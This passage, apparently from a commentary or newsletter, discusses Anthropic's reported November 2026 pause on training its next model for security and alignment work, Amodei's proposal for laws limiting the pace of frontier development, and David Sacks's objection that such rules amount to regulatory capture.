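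Anthropic slowed down alone in November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. The company also planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model this way.

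Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. It is unclear whether its six-week pause in releasing advanced models qualifies. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. The delay is also shorter than the few months that often separate leading American companies, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back if that meant losing its position.

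In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He wants Congress to impose risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development, because only a law would bind every company. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. That is a serious objection to rules that cover every small model, but a much weaker one to rules limited to the few companies that can train the most powerful models.
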